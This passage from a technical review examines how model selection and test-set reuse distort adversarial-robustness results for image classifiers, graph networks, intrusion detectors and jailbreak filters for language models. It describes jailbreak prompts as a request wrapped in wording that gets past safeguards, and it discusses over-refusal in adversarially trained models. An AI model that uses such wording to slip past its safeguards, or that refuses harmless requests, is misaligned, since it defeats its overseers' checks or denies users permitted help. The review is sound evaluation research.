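At inference, the third group solves a small optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. Computing gradients through this optimisation loop is very difficult or takes a lot of compute.

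Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the ranking. They preferred a reliable measurement to one open to every defence, and they plan to lift the restrictions if someone finds a standard test for the excluded defences.

### AutoAttack's warning flag

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a network by Xiao and colleagues, even though the network satisfied the rules. The network's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. More than ten points of the drop came from Square Attack, a random search that ran after the gradient attacks. This is suspicious because a random search should find few adversarial examples that working gradient attacks missed. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

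Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) beyond the gradient attacks. In 2021 the network of Xiao and colleagues was the only entry with this flag. AutoAttack also warns when a network appears to violate one of the three exclusions.

Researchers who run AutoAttack on validation images can also use the flag, but they need a higher threshold. On 1,000 images, 0.2 points is two images, and on 200 images a single success for Square Attack would trigger the warning. The absence of a warning is also weak evidence, because the flag compares two kinds of attack and gives no warning if a defence stops both.

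### What authors must disclose

A new RobustBench entry has to meet the three restrictions and come with a public paper. Its authors also have to share the network's parameters with the maintainers, but don't have to make them public. Authors who haven't yet shared them can enter temporarily with their own AutoAttack result, which the maintainers mark as unverified and may later remove.

The package documentation by Croce and colleagues lists twelve fields for each entry. They include the paper's title, link, authors and venue, the dataset, the attack limit, the architecture, the number of forward passes and the use of additional data. The other three are clean accuracy, the robust accuracy that the authors reported and the accuracy under AutoAttack. Neither these fields nor the entry requirements cover the validation data, the selection rule or the number of candidates. As far as these documents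 go, authors can choose the best of a hundred networks on the test images and enter it without reporting this.

In May 2026 the documentation listed 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit, none newer than 2024. A very large Wide ResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) ranked first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

A network's rank in the table depends on much more than its training method. In the diffusion-model study by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), the larger of two networks is 3.38 points more robust than the smaller. Gowal and colleagues' largest network reaches 65.87% robust accuracy with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. Readers can allow for these differences because the table shows each network's architecture and the leaderboard marks the use of extra data, but neither shows how tuning differed.

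### What a strong final attack can and cannot repair

A strong final attack corrects inflated scores. Rice and colleagues' network, for example, has a reported robust accuracy of 58% but an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%, according to the example record in Croce and colleagues' documentation. Using one attack for every model also reveals rankings that depend on PGD's weaknesses, such as GAIRAT's first place under PGD-20. The maintainers run the attack themselves, so a mistake in the authors' attack code doesn't affect the published figure.

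The maintainers repeat the attack on the submitted checkpoint but don't repeat the training, so they measure that checkpoint accurately without establishing whether it is typical of its method or the luckiest of many runs.

A strong attack does not make up for a poorly chosen baseline either. The leaderboard's TRADES entry, a 34-layer Wide ResNet from the original study, has a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Pang and colleagues obtained 53.83% from TRADES on a network of the same depth by changing the training settings. A new method that scored 53.5% would beat the leaderboard entry but not the retrained version. Both figures come from AutoAttack, so a stronger evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

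A standard final evaluation also can't undo selection on the test images. RobustBench tests every CIFAR-10 entry on the same 10,000 public images, which its authors had while developing it. Rice and colleagues, for instance, chose their released checkpoints on those images, but the RobustBench record doesn't show this. Their entry ranks 62nd, and the six networks from 59th to 64th lie within 0.66 points of one another. By the earlier estimate, choosing among ten equally good checkpoints on the test images adds about 0.34 points under the attack used for selection. If all of that carried over to AutoAttack, removing it would bring the entry level with TRADES in 64th place.

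The ImageNet ranking is less precise. The documentation's example evaluates a network on 5,000 images from the official validation set. With that many images, the top two networks, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by only six images.

### Is the usual limit representative?

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object to the test conditions. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that simple detectors, and even people, can recognise nearly all of them. Other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They add that results on small images such as CIFAR-10's don't carry over well to larger ones, on which gradient attacks are even easier to detect.

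This is a good reason not to treat a RobustBench score as a measure of security in practice, but a weaker reason to expect a detector to solve the problem. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both it and the classifier, and Carlini and colleagues would require anyone proposing such a system to test it against that attack.

Croce and colleagues took their limits on image changes from earlier research, which had set them so that a permitted change should not alter an image's true class. Most defences also train for these limits. Croce and colleagues agree that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. They argue that this kind of robustness is also useful outside security, for example in transfer learning and in making models easier to interpret. They chose AutoAttack because it needs no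 tuning, combines attacks with and without gradients, and lowered the reported accuracy of almost every model. They intend to adopt a better standard attack if one with similar compute needs appears.

RobustBench's creators also worry that developers will adapt their defences to AutoAttack, so the RobustBench website invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Developers can also adapt their defences to the perturbation limit. If they tune everything for 8/255, their method may beat a rival at that limit but lose to it at 4/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against perturbation size, which would show this.

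### Three proposals from 2026

Two recent proposals aim to reduce the compute that evaluation takes, and a third looks for weaknesses that average accuracy hides.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a testing framework that screens a network before running any long attacks. One screening score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, uses the values in the network's second-to-last layer. It compares the average distance between the centres of different classes, d_inter, with the average distance of images from the centre of their own class, d_intra:

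$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

Negative values count as zero in the score. Talluri tested the score on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and reports a rank correlation with AutoAttack of 0.82, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that both methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Computing the score took about a thirtieth of the time AutoAttack needed.

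The scores and accuracies in the published table give a different correlation, 0.87, with 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order. But three of the table's ten robust accuracies disagree with the RobustBench documentation. For example, the table lists 71.07% for a network by Pang and colleagues, while RobustBench lists 63.35%. With the RobustBench accuracies for the named networks, only 35 pairs agree and the correlation falls to 0.56.

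A second screening test flags gradient masking when the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1. This is an odd criterion, because the simplest form of masking makes the gradient vanish, which the test would miss. The framework combines this test with two other signals and detects eleven of twelve configurations known to mask gradients (92%). But Talluri chose the threshold using the same twelve configurations, so the result doesn't show how well the test would work on a new defence.

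The framework also tests networks under several kinds of change. Average accuracy across them was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Worst-case accuracy was therefore about 11 points below the average, a gap that the average alone doesn't show. The abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points, but that figure is the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to the worst case.

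In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose structural gradient alignment (SGA), a score that requires no attack. It is based on the idea that a robust network is most sensitive to pixels along the visible structures in an image. SGA computes one gradient per image, converts the image and the gradient into edge maps, and measures how well the two maps overlap.

The tests of SGA covered 38 models, including some that combine vision and language, and used ten unlabelled photographs at a time. On average, SGA put 83.72% of pairs of models in the same order as 50-step PGD, where guessing would give 50%. SGA scored fourteen classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to evaluate one of them on 1,000 images. For these fourteen, SGA agreed with AutoAttack on the order of about 89% of pairs, and PGD agreed with AutoAttack on 96.7%.

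Using SGA also requires choosing among its 4,608 possible configurations. The 83.72% agreement comes from choosing the configuration that spreads the models' scores most widely. Using the known order of a few models to choose the configuration raises agreement to 85.36%, and using the correct ranking of all the models raises it to 97.82%. Wang and colleagues present the last figure only as an upper bound.

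They suggest SGA for sorting large numbers of checkpoints before a full attack. Their tests compared finished models, though, which differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. In one group of seven models, the model most robust to PGD usually came fifth in the SGA ranking, so a shortlist of three would have missed it.

Jung and Szyller instead use canaries, which are training images they deliberately mislabel. They first train a reference network and use it to find training images that a small change could push across a decision boundary. They give 1% of the training images (500 on CIFAR-10) the label of the most likely wrong class and train a new network on the altered data. For each canary whose false label the new network has learned, they check whether PGD-20 can restore the original label within the usual limit.

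| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attacks | False labels learned | Original labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three networks have similar robust accuracy but differ widely in the last column. This may reflect a real difference in how they treat images near a boundary, although restoring a true label is probably easier than causing an error, because thousands of correctly labelled images support the true label. The percentages also refer to different sets of images, since each network learned different canaries.

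The three methods used different learning rates, weight decays and training lengths, and every experiment used one fixed seed, which weakens the comparison. With 2% canaries instead of 1%, the order of plain training and MART reverses, at 75.59% and 78.88% respectively. The canary method also requires retraining on altered data, so it can test a training procedure but cannot audit an already published network.

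### What a study should report

None of these tools can reveal how authors arrived at the network they submitted, so readers depend on the authors to report it. Each item in the following list would expose a failure that has occurred in published work or that follows from published figures.

| What to report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| The number and source of the validation images, and any choice that used test images | Selection on the test set, as in Rice and colleagues' released networks |
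| The validation attack, with its loss, steps and restarts | A weak attack favouring the wrong model, as when PGD-40 ranks first a model 3.97 points less robust than the best of six |
| The quantity maximised | A rule that suits one method, such as the equal-weight mean that puts B-MTARD first although it is seventh under AutoAttack |
| Clean and robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints | Dependence on stopping at the right time, which was worth eight points in Rice and colleagues' main run |
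| The accuracy of every method under both the validation attack and the final one | A defence that PGD overestimates, such as GAIRAT with its gap of 21 points |
| The number of settings and runs tried for each method | An advantage from luck, since the best of ten runs beats a single run of an equally good method ten times out of eleven |
| The final settings and search ranges of the baselines | A badly tuned rival, since the lead of TRADES over plain training ranges from −0.65 to 5.08 points with the settings |
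| The mean and standard deviation over several seeds | A lead within the variation between runs, such as that of TAPS over retuned IBP on handwritten digits |
| Results for each image under each final attack | A lead within the sampling error, as among the networks ranked 59th to 64th on RobustBench |
| Network size and the source of any extra data | Gains that don't come from the method, such as the 8.73 points that extra photographs added for Gowal and colleagues |
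| Accuracy at several limits, AutoAttack's warnings and the result of an adaptive attack | Masked gradients, as in the network of Xiao and colleagues |
| The selected checkpoint and the training code | Errors in the authors' own evaluation, and results that nobody else can reproduce |

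## Selection for graph models, security detectors and language models

Image classifiers are convenient for studying selection because researchers can rerun the attack, a numerical search, on every checkpoint. In other fields, the attacker may change the links in a graph, or the attacks may be recorded events or collected prompts that stay the same throughout a study. Test-set selection, unequal tuning and unsuitable objectives also occur in these fields, though not always with the same effect.

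### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using their own features and those of their neighbours. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations and the classes are research topics. An attacker adds or removes a few links to get a chosen node misclassified. An evasion attack changes the links after training, while a poisoning attack changes them before, so that the model learns from the altered graph.

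Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own against four ordinary networks and nine defences. Their procedure separates the choice of a model from the attack on it:

1. They divide the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and do this five times.
2. For each split, they train the victim (the network under attack) with every configuration in a grid of hyperparameters and keep the one that does best on unaltered validation nodes.
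3. They tune the surrogate, a network that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim, in the same way.
4. They retrain the chosen victim three times per split, attack 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly, and average the attack's success rate over the 15 runs.

Model selection took 354,501 of the study's 453,461 training runs, or 78%. Ngo and colleagues state that victims and surrogates used the same grids, but their tally of runs lists 2,187 configurations for one standard network as a victim and 243 for the same type as a surrogate. The defences had between 6 and 4,374 configurations each, so the amount of tuning differed even though the selection rule was the same. More tuning did not guarantee a better result. GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes, had only 48 configurations but was the most robust defence on the citation networks.

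Selecting on clean data suits a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. In adversarial training on images, it would favour late, overfitted checkpoints. The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is probably milder here, because the benchmark leaves out defences based on robust training. Clean selection may still weaken some defences. For example, if removing more links makes a model more robust but slightly less accurate, validation on clean nodes will favour removing fewer.

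Many earlier studies attacked victim models whose settings were fixed rather than tuned. Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by running the same attacks on fixed and tuned victims. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they tuned GraphSAGE, one of the four ordinary networks. These poisoning attacks change five links. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks. The last column averages the change in rank over all three datasets and budgets of one to five links.

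| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Average change in rank among seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | +9.3 | +0.7 | −18.5 | Down 0.1 places |
| FGA | +9.2 | +13.5 | −15.3 | Up 0.7 places |
| SGA | +16.0 | +11.6 | −7.6 | Up 1.5 places |
| Simple baseline | −13.9 | −3.5 | −17.9 | Down 3.2 places |

The simple baseline would have looked much more competitive with the published attacks if the victims had been fixed. But for GCN, the most widely used of the four networks, tuning changed no attack's rank by more than about half a place on average. Whether model selection affects the ranking can therefore depend on the choice of victim.

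The new ranking can't be compared with a single published one, because the original papers used different victim models, data splits and target nodes. The paper that introduced PR-BCD, for example, didn't compare it with Nettack or FGA. In the new results, newer attacks don't consistently rank higher. Nettack, from 2018, is the oldest of the six published attacks and still ranks first on the citation networks, with an average rank of 1.64. On two networks of web pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes, Nettack's average rank is 5.48 and FGA leads with 1.92. Some leads are also small. With one changed link on Cora, PR-BCD succeeds against GCN in 32.1% of evasion attacks and Nettack in 29.6%, but both rates vary by four or five percentage points from run to run.

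The choice of target nodes also changed the success rates. Earlier studies usually picked targets by how confidently the victim model classified them. Ngo and colleagues added the nodes with the most and fewest links, and the well-connected nodes were much harder to attack. On PubMed, adding both groups lowered the success rates of the six published attacks on GCN by 22 to 24 percentage points for evasion with one changed link.

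Attack success rates measured only on correctly classified nodes are not comparable with robust accuracy on images, which also counts errors made without an attack. On one of the web-page networks, GNNGuard removed every link, so changing links could not affect its predictions and all seven attacks had a success rate of zero. That rate does not measure how many nodes GNNGuard classified correctly before the attacks. On the other web-page network, it was the second most vulnerable of eight defences, with an average success rate of 31% for one changed link.

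The benchmark also leaves out adaptive attacks on each defence, so its ranking of them is less reliable than one might expect from the amount of tuning.

### Intrusion detectors

*Where the Numbers Come From* studies attack detection in recorded computer activity. Its experiments on checkpoint selection don't use inputs altered to fool the detector, so they provide evidence about selection but not about adversarial robustness.

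The detectors use provenance graphs, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose links are the interactions between them. They train on a period of normal activity, then flag nodes that later behave unusually. The main score is attack detection precision (ADP). To compute it, researchers go down the detector's list of suspicious nodes, record the share of attack campaigns found at each level of precision, and combine these shares into a number between 0 and 1.

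One experiment compares ten trained graph neural networks with ten simpler linear encoders on data from a computer called CADETS, using only each node's type as input. The graph networks have a large advantage on average when the checkpoint with the lowest loss on normal validation data is used. The averages are much closer at the final checkpoint, where the linear encoders are slightly ahead, and when the checkpoint is chosen using the test labels.

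The validation rule hurts the linear encoder because it selects the first checkpoint for six of the ten models. The linear encoder's average ADP is 0.39 at the final checkpoint, but other figures in the audit imply that it is only about 0.02 under the validation rule. A model can evidently have low loss on normal activity and still rank attacks poorly.

A programming error gave the linear encoder extra information, so the comparison doesn't show which encoder is better. The error multiplied some nodes' features by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of incoming interactions the node has in the current batch. A feature of 1 became 2 for a node with one such interaction and 1.5 for a node with two, so the encoder could learn how active a node was. In five retrained pairs of models with identical inputs, correcting the error lowered average ADP on CADETS from 0.220 to 0.001.

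A larger comparison uses the corrected code and richer features. It covers 40 trained models each of Orthrus, which has a graph network, and Velox, which has a linear encoder, on two computers. Each model has seven checkpoints to choose from.

| Computer | Detector | Highest ADP on test labels | Final checkpoint | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
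| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.277 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

When models are selected without the test labels, the scores fall by about half, but Orthrus still leads on CADETS and Velox on THEIA. On a version of CADETS with training and test data in chronological order, which system has the higher average depends on the selection rule, although their uncertainty intervals overlap in every case.

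Most of the gain from test selection comes from picking a different checkpoint for each model, using the labels on which that model is then scored. The audit also chooses each model's epoch by the average test score of the other 39 models. This would keep most of the gain if one earlier epoch were better than the last for models in general, but the resulting scores are within 0.04 of those at the final checkpoint.

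The effect is far larger than the fraction of a percentage point estimated for image classifiers, even though there are only seven candidates. The small amount of attack data probably explains this. Only 68 of the 281,585 scored nodes in CADETS are labelled as part of an attack, and they belong to three campaigns. A checkpoint's score can jump if it happens to rank one node from a campaign much higher. By the formula for the best of several equally good candidates, random variation between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.18 would be enough to produce the drop of 0.245 for Orthrus on CADETS.

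The audit found that the code for four of nine released detectors used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. The audited version of PIDSMaker, the framework that recommends tuning all systems with the same protocol, selects the checkpoint with the highest test ADP for every system. Using the same protocol doesn't fix the problem, because it gives every system the same access to the test labels.

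The size of the validation set matters for a different reason than with images. Some detectors raise an alert when a node's score exceeds the highest score in the validation period. If normal nodes behave alike in both periods, the expected number of false alarms is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{false alarms}] = \frac{N_{\text{test}}}{N_{\text{val}}+1}$$

where N counts normal nodes. On CADETS, with 111,331 validation nodes, this gives about 2.5 false alarms, and the model examined in the audit raised two. With random samples of 500 validation nodes, the formula gives about 560 and the median over 100 samples was 464. Neither the model nor its test scores had changed.

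### What counts as held out for a language model

A harmful prompt to a language model often has two parts, the request and the wording an attacker adds to get past the model's safeguards. A test prompt can therefore have a new request, new attack wording or both.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits its 510 harmful requests into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, so developers can tune attacks and defences without using the test requests. If they tune and test a defence with the same attacks, the result measures how well the defence handles new requests but gives little evidence of how it handles new attacks. The sets are also small, so at an attack success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points on the 410 test requests and five on the 100 validation requests.

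The difference between the two kinds of novelty also matters for filters, which screen prompts before they reach a language model. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained such filters on nine public collections with 43,523 prompts in total. In one experiment they divided all the prompts at random. In another they trained on four collections and tested on the other five, including HarmBench. A third used disguised versions of the randomly divided prompts.

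With a random split, the same attack wording can appear in both the training and test sets, wrapped around different requests. Majhi and colleagues checked that no identical text appeared in both, but this check doesn't catch near-copies. Splitting by collection is stricter but doesn't guarantee that the test requests are new. The prompts in JailBreakV-28K, one of the four training collections, were built from the requests in RedTeam-2K, the largest of the five test collections.

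The next table gives F1 scores on the five test collections. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts the filter flags). Gemma-2B and DeBERTa-v3 are neural language models adapted as filters, and LightGBM is a set of decision trees that uses word frequencies.

| Filter | Trained on the other four collections | Trained on a random share of all nine |
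|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |

The LightGBM score in the last column comes from an appendix, and its training data are inferred from the description there. If LightGBM was trained on a random share of all nine collections, its training data would include about 70% of the prompts in the five test collections, unless someone removed the overlap. LightGBM scores far below DeBERTa-v3 when the test collections are held out of training, but slightly above it when they are not.

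In the main comparison, LightGBM scores 0.948 on disguised prompts and Gemma-2B scores 0.687, which Majhi and colleagues present as a major advantage of the simpler filter. But the same appendix gives LightGBM 0.346 on these prompts. The most likely explanation is that the higher-scoring version was trained on disguised prompts and the other was not. If so, LightGBM would trail Gemma-2B by 34 points when both are trained only on ordinary prompts.

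### Choosing against over-refusal

A language model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score on a benchmark of harmful requests. Researchers who select an adversarially trained model only by its resistance to attacks therefore risk choosing one that over-refuses, meaning that it also rejects harmless requests. Over-refusal corresponds to lost clean accuracy in an image classifier, and the same remedies apply, such as requiring the model to answer a minimum share of harmless requests.

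Mazeika and colleagues checked the general ability of their adversarially trained model on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation. Such a test can reveal a broad loss of ability, but it is less suited to detecting over-refusal, which mostly affects harmless questions that sound dangerous. Validation data therefore need to include such questions.

F1 can rank prompt filters badly when the test data contain few harmless prompts. The five held-out collections of Majhi and colleagues contain 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.985. PromptGuard, a published filter, flags all 100 harmless prompts and has an F1 of 0.984. Mamba-130M, a small neural network that Majhi and colleagues trained, lets 58% of the harmless prompts through and catches 97.5% of the harmful ones, but its F1 is slightly lower, at 0.981. Averaging the share of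 harmless prompts let through and the share of harmful prompts caught gives 78% for Mamba-130M and 50% for PromptGuard.

### Rechecking a jailbreak classifier's checkpoint

Majhi and colleagues also tested whether their choice of a Mamba-130M checkpoint had inflated its results. They reported the checkpoint with the highest average F1 over seven evaluation tasks, which included hate speech, toxic language and personal data as well as jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards). In the main text they say they selected using only validation scores, but in the appendix that reports this check they call the original choice "test-driven".

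For each of six tasks, they compared the test score of the checkpoint with the best validation score to that of the checkpoint with the best test score. The largest difference in F1 was 0.019, for toxic language. On the three jailbreak tests, the difference was at most 0.001.

Several features of the study make a small gap likely. There were only twelve checkpoints from one stage of training, and the filter was already accurate. If all twelve were equally good and any two disagreed on 2% of the 5,924 prompts in the random-split test, choosing the best on the test set would inflate accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The validation and test prompts also came from the same mixture of sources, and no attack adapted to the checkpoint, so validation and test did not differ the way PGD and AutoAttack do. On the held-out collections, F1 could hardly reveal a difference, since flagging every prompt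 scores 0.985.

The gap for toxic language may have a different cause. The same late checkpoint is listed as best on validation data for all six tasks, even though further jailbreak training made the filter worse at the other tasks. This suggests that a single validation score, probably from jailbreak data, determined the choice for every task. The difference of 0.019 would then come from validating on the wrong task rather than from luck on the test set.

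Majhi and colleagues compared two checkpoints on the jailbreak tests but reported a third, chosen by the rule that averages over tasks. It scores 0.002 to 0.004 lower on those tests than the checkpoint with the best validation score, so their choice did not inflate the jailbreak results. On toxic language it scores 0.013 higher. Averaging over tasks slightly lowered jailbreak detection but improved performance elsewhere, and it affected the jailbreak results more than the choice between validation and test data did.

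### How the domains compare

| Domain | What is held out | Attack used in validation | Did the selection rule change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Often about 1,000 training images, sometimes nothing | Usually PGD, rerun on each checkpoint | Yes, when defences differed in how much PGD overstated their robustness |
| Graph networks | A random tenth of the nodes, in five different splits | None | Yes for attacks on some victims, but hardly for GCN |
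| Intrusion detectors | A period of normal activity, though some released code also uses test labels | None, or the recorded attacks in the test data | Not in the main comparison, although scores fell by about half |
| Jailbreak filters | A random share of the prompts, or whole collections | Collected prompts that stay the same | Not tested for checkpoints, but the choice of training and test collections did |

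The image results apply most directly to language models that train against attacks. Their developers also need to run a new attack on each checkpoint, and an attack that takes little compute may again favour the wrong checkpoint. Among the systems with fixed test data, the intrusion detectors needed more attack campaigns and a selection rule that didn't use the test labels, and the filters needed more harmless prompts and strictly separate training and test sources. A stronger validation attack would not have fixed the problems found in these systems.
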